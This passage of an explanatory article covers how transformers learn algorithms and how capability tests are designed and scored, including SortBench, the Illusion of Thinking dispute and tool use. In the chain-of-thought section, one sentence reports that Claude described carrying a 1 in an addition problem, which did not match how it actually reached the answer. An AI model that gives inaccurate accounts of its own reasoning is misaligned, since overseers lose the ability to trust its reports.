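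The learned shortcuts were also fragile. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when the share of ones differed from the 50% used in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks first count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd, so they fail on counts they rarely encountered in training. Of random 100-bit strings, 99.8% have between 35 and 65 ones, so such a network would rarely, if ever, have trained on a string with 80. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, stayed perfectly accurate because they don't rely on the count.

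### Two learned ways to track a state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of transformers that had learned to track rearrangements of objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on text and others starting from random weights, to output the objects' order after each rearrangement. They generated a million sequences of 100 arbitrary rearrangements of three or five objects and used 90% of them for training.

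The researchers first predicted how different methods would show up in measurements. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, each layer should make the correct order readable at one more position. If it combined rearrangements in pairs, the number of such positions should double with each layer. They tested these predictions with probes and an interchange intervention. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, then copied its activity at the first few positions from one run into the other, one layer at a time, to see how far the effect of that difference had spread.

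All the models they analysed showed the doubling pattern, but only some used the pairwise method directly. The others first determined the parity of the overall rearrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. This narrowed the 120 possible orders of five objects to 60, and the models then used pairwise combination to choose among those. In their early layers, some attention heads attended mainly to the odd rearrangements, which is what a model would need to count them. When the researchers restored only part of the activity in the middle layers, these models tended to give an order of the wrong parity.

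Models of the second type therefore combine a heuristic with an algorithm. They learned in two stages, first parity over the whole sequence and then the exact order. Both types were nearly perfect up to about the training length, then failed abruptly. The purely pairwise models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did. In the others, parity stayed correct at greater lengths than the exact order did.

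The method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the pairwise method and the parity method. Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method if they were pretrained and the parity method if they were not. Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity method, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the pairwise one. Training on artificial documents with recurring topics pushed models that started from random weights toward the pairwise method.

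Li and colleagues point out that these patterns are necessary for each method but not sufficient, so the models may differ in detail from the idealised versions. The evidence against the alternatives is stronger. A fixed-depth method exists for three objects, but no model appeared to use it.

### Longer inputs than in training

A network that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it to inputs longer than any in its training data. Whether it does so is called length generalisation. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a rule for predicting it. They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

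1. One transformer, with the same weights, can do the task at every length.
2. A short program can express the solution in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The paper's simplest example is counting from one number to another. The program finds the two endpoints, looks at the last number written, and either adds one or stops. These steps don't depend on how long the count is. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100.

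The conjecture fits many other tasks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises results showing that transformers generalise to longer inputs on counting, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying a list without repeats, but not on ordinary addition, the odd-or-even task, or copying with repeats. When Zhou and colleagues changed the format of addition and the odd-or-even task so that short programs existed for them, the networks generalised on those tasks too.

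The conjecture is meant to predict behaviour, and it does not imply that the weights contain the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it. It argues that a small transformer might find the program by chance, but that a large one starting from random weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until one proves useful.

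Whether a model learns to sort longer lists can depend on the details of training. Gatmiry and colleagues' two types of sorting model had the same design and training data, but only one type worked on longer lists. Awasthi and Gupta trained models on lists of up to 20 numbers. The models failed on lists of 100, but more training data raised their accuracy on lists of 50 from 64% to almost 90%. These results fit a weak reading of the conjecture, since Zhou and colleagues count any substantial success beyond the training length and ran their main comparison on inputs only 10 longer. Awasthi and Gupta's training data may also have been too uniform, because 80% of the lists had five numbers or fewer.

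The position encoding can hinder length generalisation, because training on short inputs never adjusts the vectors for later positions. Gatmiry and colleagues left positions out for this reason, but they went too far in claiming that a model which encodes absolute positions cannot generalise to longer inputs. The counting models did so with learned absolute positions. Zhou and colleagues had packed several examples into each training text, so short examples also appeared at late positions. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy on longer odd-or-even problems, though not to 100%, by randomly shifting the positions during training. Removing the position encoding had a similar effect.

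Another obstacle is that attention spreads more thinly across tokens as the input grows, as Veličković and colleagues proved for scores within a fixed range. Counting by averages has a related problem, because the MLP layer has to distinguish ever smaller differences. In a string of 100 bits, 50 ones give an average of 0.50 and 51 give 0.51, but in a string of 10,000 bits, 5,000 ones give 0.5000 and 5,001 give 0.5001. This is one reason why the theory lets precision grow with $\log n$. Zhou and colleagues avoid the thinning in their conjecture by allowing infinite weights, which let attention focus entirely on one token at any length. Trained weights are finite, so Zhou and colleagues do not expect trained models to be perfectly accurate at every length.

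### Recovering the programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that generalise contain short programs. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. They then translated each network into a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a linear step can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream.

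An exact translation of a network into a program can be enormous. For finding the most common character, a network with four layers of four heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Researchers reduced it to three lines by removing every part that had little effect on the output and replacing the remaining matrices with simple operations where possible. In the shorter program, attention measures how often each character occurs, and the output is the most frequent one.

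They counted a program as successful if it gave the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Besides algorithmic tasks, they tested formal languages, sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets:

| Tasks | Networks generalised? | Number of tasks | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
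| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Several of the programs used familiar mechanisms. The one for copying a list without repeats consisted of a previous-token head and an induction head. The sorting program attended to the smallest number larger than the current one, as other sorting models do. A network for brackets nested up to four deep compared the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Because the marker occurs once, the network can use its share to determine how much one bracket counts for, similar to the counting trick in RASP.

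The recovered programs are good evidence that ordinary training can find short, general procedures. The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute them to networks that don't contain a short program, but they measured agreement on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a network that follows a simple procedure on short inputs and behaves erratically on long ones could fail too. The method can also miss a program that is there, for instance when the linear replacement doesn't work. Nobody has yet extracted such programs from a large language model, although induction heads in these models work like the copying program.

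### Writing down the intermediate state

A model that writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can carry out more successive rounds of computation than its depth alone allows, because each written token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can carry out up to $L(T+1)$ successive rounds. With 96 layers and 100 written tokens, that is 9,696 rounds instead of 96.

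For the swaps, the model can write the order after each one: BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA, CEBAD. Suppose each order is a single token. At every step, one attention head retrieves the last order written and another retrieves the next unused swap. An MLP layer then needs only a table of 1,200 entries, one for each pairing of the 120 orders with the 10 possible swaps. The same table works for every swap. Only finding the next unused swap depends on the length of the list, and the model can do this by matching positions in the list to positions in the written steps.

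The proofs rely on the same idea. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, they typically show that a transformer can imitate a simple computer by storing the machine's state and memory in the tokens it writes. How much power this adds depends on the number of steps. The main results for linear and logarithmic numbers of steps come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) by Merrill and Sabharwal, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for polynomial numbers:

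| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with working memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least every finite-state system, including the five objects |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |
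| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because, for an input of a million tokens, it is only about 20 tokens, far too few to record the state after every swap. The claim that written steps add power also depends on the unproved assumption that P is larger than TC0. The model also needs enough precision to track positions in the text as it grows. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) allows the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the written steps.

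*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits. It tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. Three were inherently serial, meaning that no known method solves them in a number of successive steps that stays fixed as the input grows. On those three, the transformers could produce the right answer only with written steps.

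Even without a separate chain of thought, a model can use the answer it has written so far as its working. The sorting models use the last number written to track how far they have got. Zhou and colleagues describe repeated token prediction as an outer loop around a program with no loops of its own. A model can't use this loop well for ordinary addition, because it has to write the leading digit before it has worked through the carries. If it writes the answer backwards, it needs only the current digits and the previous carry to work out each new carry.

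These proofs concern what some setting of the weights can compute, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave open how well models learn to use the extra steps. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training transformers to write the state after each input, with attention biased towards recent tokens. On the odd-or-even task and on nested brackets, these networks stayed perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training, where one-pass networks failed. Writing out the states is slower, because a sequence of $n$ inputs takes $n$ passes instead of one.

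The format of the steps also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that a badly chosen format made it harder for models to find the most common token, a task that networks can do without written steps. If each step is difficult to compute, the model has more chances to make a mistake. A large language model may also write steps that do not match how it reached its answer, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1 in an addition problem.

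A network can also compute in more steps without writing anything, by applying the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* trains such networks with more repetitions for longer problems. They generalised to longer inputs better than the paper's baselines on tasks such as addition, copying and the odd-or-even task.

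## How controlled tests are built and scored

A model that can write out its steps may solve problems that it would fail in a single pass, so a test score means little unless the test conditions are known. A controlled test fixes those conditions in advance, and each condition helps rule out an alternative explanation for a right or wrong answer.

### What each choice rules out

| Choice | Example | Explanation it helps to rule out |
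|---|---|---|
| Freshly generated items | A new random list for every question | The model memorised the answers |
| A dial for difficulty | Lists of 2, 4, 8 and up to 256 items | The chosen size happened to be easy or hard |
| Held-out values, lengths or combinations | Training on lists of 16, testing on lists of 64 | The method works only on inputs like those in training |
| A fixed prompt | The same short instruction for every model | One model had clearer instructions |
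| Stated aids | Written steps allowed, code forbidden | A program did the work |
| Several attempts | 25 answers per problem size | The result was luck |
| Separate scores | One each for order, completeness and format | A formatting slip looks like a failure to sort |

The modular addition studies held out combinations of numbers from training, and the sorting studies held out lengths. With a commercial model, testers usually have to draw items from a set so large that the model is unlikely to have seen the ones they choose, as in the test of induction heads with repeated random tokens.

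Some tasks have too few versions for this. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, has one standard starting position for each number of disks, and its solution is widely available online. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) therefore describes a version with ten disks labelled in random order instead of by size. There are 3,628,800 ways to label ten disks, so a memorised list of moves helps little.

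Even new items can contain cues to the answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked models about steel beams and spinning disks, including impossible cases where the load or speed was beyond the point of collapse. If the impossible beams had the largest loads, a model could identify them without calculating. The researchers therefore checked how often a randomly chosen impossible item had a higher load or speed than a randomly chosen possible one. This happened 94% to 100% of the time in an earlier set of problems, but 48% to 57% of the time in the new set, close to the 50% expected by chance.

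A low score is less conclusive when it comes from few attempts. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be about 11%, because a model with that rate fails 25 times in a row about one time in twenty. Some studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass@25 of 93%. That figure is useful if there is a way to identify the correct answer, but it is a poor measure of how reliable a single answer is.

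### SortBench

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven language models on sorting. For each of 18 tasks, a program generated ten lists at each of eight lengths, doubling from 2 to 256, for 1,440 lists in total. Three basic tasks used whole numbers, decimals and English words. Nine advanced tasks used harder material, such as negative numbers, random strings and words that all began with the same three letters.

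The other six tasks were diagnostic. In three of them the lists were already in order, so the model only had to copy them. If it dropped items here too, sorting was not the cause. In the other three every item appeared twice, which tested whether the model kept duplicates.

Herbold instructed the models to sort "according to the common sorting of the used data type in Python" and to output only the list. The prompt contained no solved examples. Herbold wanted to measure sorting without help from careful prompting, so better prompts might have produced higher scores.

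Herbold scored order, faithfulness to the input and format separately. The score for order uses *UP*, the share of all pairs in the output that are in the wrong order, and *UN*, the same share for neighbours only. The score for faithfulness uses $I^+$ and $I^-$, the numbers of added and missing items divided by the length of the input:

$$S = 1-\frac{UP+UN}{2}, \qquad F = 1-\frac{I^{+}+I^{-}}{2}.$$

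The format score *V* is 1 for a valid Python list, 0.75 for a small fault such as a missing closing bracket, 0.5 for a list that needs special handling to read, and 0 if there is no readable list. The total is

$$V\cdot\frac{S+F}{2}.$$

Suppose a model receives [16, 5, 10, 8] and returns [5, 10, 8]. It has lost the 16 and put 10 before 8.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *UP* | 1 of 3 pairs is out of order | 0.333 |
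| *UN* | 1 of 2 neighbouring pairs is out of order | 0.5 |
| Order, *S* | 1 − (0.333 + 0.5)/2 | 0.583 |
| $I^+$ and $I^-$ | nothing added, 1 of 4 items missing | 0 and 0.25 |
| Faithfulness, *F* | 1 − (0 + 0.25)/2 | 0.875 |
| Format, *V* | valid list | 1 |
| Total | 1 × (0.583 + 0.875)/2 | 0.729 |

Exact-match scoring would give this answer 0. If the closing bracket were also missing, the total would drop to 0.547.

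A score of 0.729 makes such a poor answer look better than it is. A program that returned a randomly ordered list of different items unchanged would get 0.5 for order, since half the pairs are out of order on average, and 1 for faithfulness, for a total of 0.75. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the same total on the advanced tasks (0.750). It was much better at ordering than such a program (0.892) but lost points for altered items and faulty format. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

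These are some of the results from early 2025, averaged over all tasks:

| Model | Total | Order | Faithfulness | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.819 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.704 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-r1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.524 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

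Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4o at ordering but had a lower total score, largely because it often left out the closing bracket. DeepSeek-r1, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers, often ended with an explanation of sorting or a supposed formula for the numbers instead of a list. Its unreadable answers followed the longest reasoning, and Herbold suggests that this length pushed the original instruction too far back in the text.

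The totals weight lists in proportion to their length. The eight lengths add up to 510, so the 256-item lists account for half of each model's score. The gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o was statistically significant only at that length.

One advanced task was to sort number words alphabetically, so that "one", "two", "three" becomes "one", "three", "two". The o3-mini model often converted the words to 1, 2 and 3 and sorted them by value. Such an answer gets full marks for order but none for faithfulness, because it contains none of the original items. The models that did not write reasoning first did not make this mistake. When Herbold tried one of these lists twice in ChatGPT, the model sorted it once alphabetically and once by value.

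The prompt only implied alphabetical order, because Python sorts strings that way, so this result isn't strong evidence that o3-mini could not sort words. Running the same lists with "sort alphabetically" in the prompt would show whether the model had misinterpreted the instruction.

### Altered and impossible problems

Another way to test for memorised answers is to change a familiar problem. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school mathematics questions into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers but keep the solution method. Models at the time often did worse when only the numbers changed. If a model applies a general method, new names should make no difference. A drop in accuracy with new numbers is weaker evidence of memorisation because they can make the arithmetic harder, for example by adding a carry.

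A change to a problem can also alter the answer while keeping the wording familiar. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still answers seven is probably repeating the familiar solution.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) examined how familiar puzzles can mislead models. Three people marked the answers to 149 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right and GPT-4o got 29.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote out its reasoning, solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, but it failed 25 that the older model had solved. The average scores show only the net lead of 12 puzzles.

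Test suites that generate their own problems automate much of this work. CLRS-Text (2024) produces text versions of textbook algorithms, such as sorting and searching a graph, with new inputs each time. Reasoning Gym (2025) has more than a hundred problem generators with adjustable difficulty, and it checks answers automatically. A tester can make new items whenever the old ones may have entered the training data.

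Impossible problems test whether a model notices that no answer exists. Yang and Wang gave 12 models problems about beams, some loaded past the point of collapse and others able to bear their loads. They asked for four quantities, one of which had no valid value after collapse. They also asked for a single label, "solved" or "cannot solve". Separately, they asked the models to calculate the collapse load.

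Anthropic's Opus 5 calculated the limit correctly in all ten separate questions but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams. Some of its replies stated that the load was too high but still carried the label "solved". When the researchers took a new set of problems and asked only whether the load was possible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible design and no valid one. A tester who used only the full question and a single label could therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't recognise an impossible beam. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, did better on the full question and rejected all 70 impossible items.

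### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Most of these choices came up in a dispute that began in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n-1$ moves |
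| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2-1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too | 11 moves for *n* = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones | Depends on the arrangement |

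"The Illusion of Thinking" uses puzzles because a program can generate them at any size and check every move. The paper also questions the standard mathematics tests. Models scored lower on the 2025 edition of one competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had found the 2025 edition easier. This suggests that some of the older problems were in the training data.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model could use code. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each problem size.

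On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones. The reasoning models also started to write less near the size at which they began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with 5 disks (31 moves) but began to fail at about 8 (255 moves).

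Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt. The models only had to carry out the method, but they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably follow an algorithm and lacked general problem-solving ability for such tasks.

**Output length.** Critics objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could write. If each move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191-move solution for 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit. The prompt also asked for complete lists of moves in the reasoning, and writing the list twice would take about as many tokens for 12 disks, but only about 5,000 for 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from the revised paper. They replied that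 the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, well within the limit, and that with 8 disks the first wrong move came at around move 40. The objection is right about the largest puzzles but does not explain why the models began to fail at smaller sizes.

**Unsolvable items.** *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the original test for including puzzles with no solution. River Crossing cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues also removed these sizes, and pointed out that the models mostly failed already with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided the problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which is solvable at every size.

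*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a puzzle that takes more moves to solve is not necessarily harder. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas River Crossing requires searching for moves that keep everyone safe. This would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks but usually went wrong by the fourth or fifth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. The revised paper uses size mainly to compare results within one puzzle.

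The comment also describes a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others had very high accuracy and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could express the method, but not that they could have devised it, since such programs are common in textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues forbid tools for the same reason, and compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher can see whether they understand the method.

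By this point, the two sides agreed that the models knew the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves. They disagreed about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning.

### Small errors in a long procedure

As with the digits of a long sum, a solution of *L* moves is right with probability $p^L$ if each move is right with probability *p*. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles *L*, so accuracy can drop sharply without a sharp change in the model:

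| Disks | Moves | Solved if *p* = 0.99 | Solved if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

With *p* = 0.99, the model goes from usually succeeding at 5 disks to nearly always failing at 8, much like the models in the Apple study. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It failed at 8 disks, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong, so errors could still build up over a long solution.

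A constant error rate per move can't fully explain the failures. If the rate were constant, the first mistake in Tower of Hanoi should come at about the same point whatever the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10. A constant rate also can't explain why models fail within a few moves in River Crossing, unless each move there is much harder.

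*A model of errors in transformers* varies the length of the answer while keeping the size of the puzzle fixed. The puzzle was always a Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, but the model had to give only the first *c* moves. The prompt explained how to use the move number in binary to find which disk to move. For example, move 6 is 110 in binary, and its last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still dropped sharply as *c* increased, so it can collapse even when the puzzle doesn't get larger.

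Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that a model using an algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests the model is using heuristics. But they calculate the chance of solving a puzzle as $p^L$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each step right and $L$ is the number of steps. This formula produces an abrupt drop even for a model that applies the right rule at every step with a small chance of error.

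"The Illusion of Thinking" tests models on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. The paper's published procedure for checking answers requires only that the space in between is occupied, so it would accept a red checker jumping over another red one. An automatic check applies the same rule to every answer, so a mistake in the rule can make the marks consistently wrong.

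### Splitting the work into single moves

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reviews two 2025 studies of how reliably models carry out long procedures. Sinha and colleagues argued that models do worse after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the text. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by using a separate model call for each move, with only the current position in the prompt, and taking a vote among several answers. They reported completing a million-step task without an error, which corresponds to 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

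Voting works well when the right answer is the most common one at every step. Suppose that there are two candidate moves, that each vote is right with probability *r*, and that voting stops when one move is *k* votes ahead. The right move then wins with probability

$$\frac{r^k}{r^k+(1-r)^k}.$$

With *r* = 0.92 and a lead of 6, the chance of getting all 4,095 moves right for 12 disks is 99.8%. With *r* = 0.4, more votes make the result worse, since raising the lead from 3 to 6 lowers the right move's chance of winning from 23% to 8%.

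Pushkin and Abbé gave models the solution method and forbade tools. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzle alone.

They dealt with the hard steps by having the model look ahead. When several answers for the next move disagreed, their method, LEAD, asked for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and took the vote from those longer answers. An early mistake can lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. These are the results for GPT-5.2, set to use little reasoning:

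| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Solved, one move at a time with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The models in the Apple study had begun to fail at about 4 checkers of each colour, or 24 moves. The comparison exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, because an outside program now divided the work and counted the votes. But the middle column is useful because it shows which sizes the models fail at. A model that solves size 16 but not size 15 has trouble with particular positions, not a general limit between those sizes, and a test of only one or two sizes could easily miss this.

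### With and without code in 2026

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compared recent models with and without the ability to run code. The task was new, which avoids the problem of familiar solutions. The model has to work out a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term has its own on-off switch and three other bits out of 12. It contributes a 1 if its switch and all three bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms contribute a 1.

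The prompt gives the terms already known and 32 examples in which the next term is switched on. For each example, the model has to calculate what the known terms contribute and remove it from the output, which leaves only the new term's contribution. If the known terms contribute 1 and the output is 0, the new term must have contributed 1, so its three bits are all 1 in that example. The model can identify the three bits by comparing examples. There are 220 possible sets of three bits, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

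The researchers designed the examples to block shortcuts:

- They chose each term at random, so the known terms give no hint about the next one.
- Each term's three bits are all 1 in about half the examples, so simple counts reveal little.
- About half of the known terms are switched on in each example, so the output looks random to anyone who ignores them.

They also ran simulated solvers that used only part of the information. With 31 or more known terms, all of these partial solvers failed, while a solver that used all the information succeeded.

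More known terms mean more calculation but no new kind of step. With 15 known terms, the 32 examples contain about 240 switched-on terms to check, and with 255 they contain about 4,080. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both set to high reasoning effort, had these results:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
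| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to GPT-5.6 Sol ended in server errors. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 44 of 46 to 44 of 50, which is still far above the result without code.

A follow-up with two smaller Qwen models examined why code helps. The models first solved a step by writing and running a program. For the next step, the program was still in their context, but they could not run it. Their accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise did not help. Having the right procedure was not enough when a model had to carry it out in text, as Shojaee and colleagues had also found in 2025 when they put the solution method in the prompt.

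The Apple study's central observation, that accuracy without tools collapses once a procedure becomes long enough, therefore still held for these 2026 models. The conclusion that the models lack general problem-solving ability has less support. Koplow and colleagues' task required the models to write a program for an unfamiliar problem, and with code they solved nearly all of the largest versions. None of these studies asked the newest models to solve the four original puzzles in a single response, so they don't show the puzzle size at which those models would begin to fail.

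## What outputs can and cannot show about a capability

Suppose that a model answers 10,000 random sums of two five-digit numbers without writing any steps or running code, and gets them all right. The conclusion that it has an algorithm for addition depends on three further premises:

1. The model had not stored the answers.
2. Its success on these sums carries over to all 10 billion possible ones.
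3. Only an algorithm could get them all right.

A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test gave the model a fair chance to use it.

### Stored answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now called Blockhead, that appears intelligent because it has memorised a huge table of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses whether language models work the same way, and points out that the training objective reveals little about how a model does a task.

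For addition, counting can make a lookup table implausible. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers with about 10 million weights. There are 10 billion possible five-digit sums, or a thousand for every weight, which is far too many for the network to store each answer separately. Each training run used at most 4 million examples, or 0.04% of the possible sums, so a random test of 10,000 would include only about four the network had seen. Most of the networks still got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong.

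This argument is weaker for a commercial model with hundreds of billions of weights, but a tester can strengthen it by using longer numbers, since there are about $10^{20}$ sums of two ten-digit numbers.

### Errors that a random test misses

A test on random inputs can mislead about the whole class of inputs if the hardest ones are rare. The hardest addition problems are those in which a carry travels through many columns. In 55,555 + 44,446, the units add to 11 and every other column adds to 9. Each column therefore passes a carry to the next, and even the first digit of the answer, 100,001, depends on the units.

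Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45, and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The probability that a carry starts in the units and passes through all the other columns is therefore

$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045,$$

or 0.0045%. A model that fails only on these sums has an accuracy of 99.9955%. The probability that 10,000 random sums include none of them is

$$(1-0.000045)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.64.$$

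The tester would miss the fault about 64% of the time and would need about 67,000 random sums for a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

The same calculation works for less severe faults. Suppose that a model decides whether a carry enters a column by checking a limited number of columns to the right, and assumes that there is no carry if they all add up to 9:

| Columns checked | Five-digit sums it gets wrong | Expected errors in 10,000 random sums |
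|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 1,739 |
| 2 | 1.35% | 135 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 9 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 0.45 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

Only the last procedure is correct for all five-digit sums, but a random test of this size often can't distinguish it from the one that checks four columns.

Quirke and colleagues give a much higher frequency, about 2%, for a class of sums that they illustrate with 11,111 + 88,889. Their figure matches $0.45^5$, or 1.8%, the probability that all five columns produce a carry by themselves. In their example, only the units column does so, and the other columns pass the carry on. Their figure of about 0.03% for the hardest ten-digit sums likewise matches $0.45^{10}$, but the probability that a carry starts in the units and passes through the nine other columns is only $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. Fewer than one in 2,000 tests of a million random ten-digit sums each would include such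 a case.

The remedy is to construct hard cases deliberately. Quirke and colleagues did this in training. They altered 60% of the examples to make rare cases more common, in one method by changing some digits so that more columns added up to 9. A tester could use a few hundred such sums to reveal faults that a much larger random test would probably miss.

If a model makes no errors in 10,000 random sums, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on *random* sums is below about 0.03%. But sums in actual use aren't random. Prices often end in 99, for example, and adding one cent to 999.99 sends a carry through all five columns.

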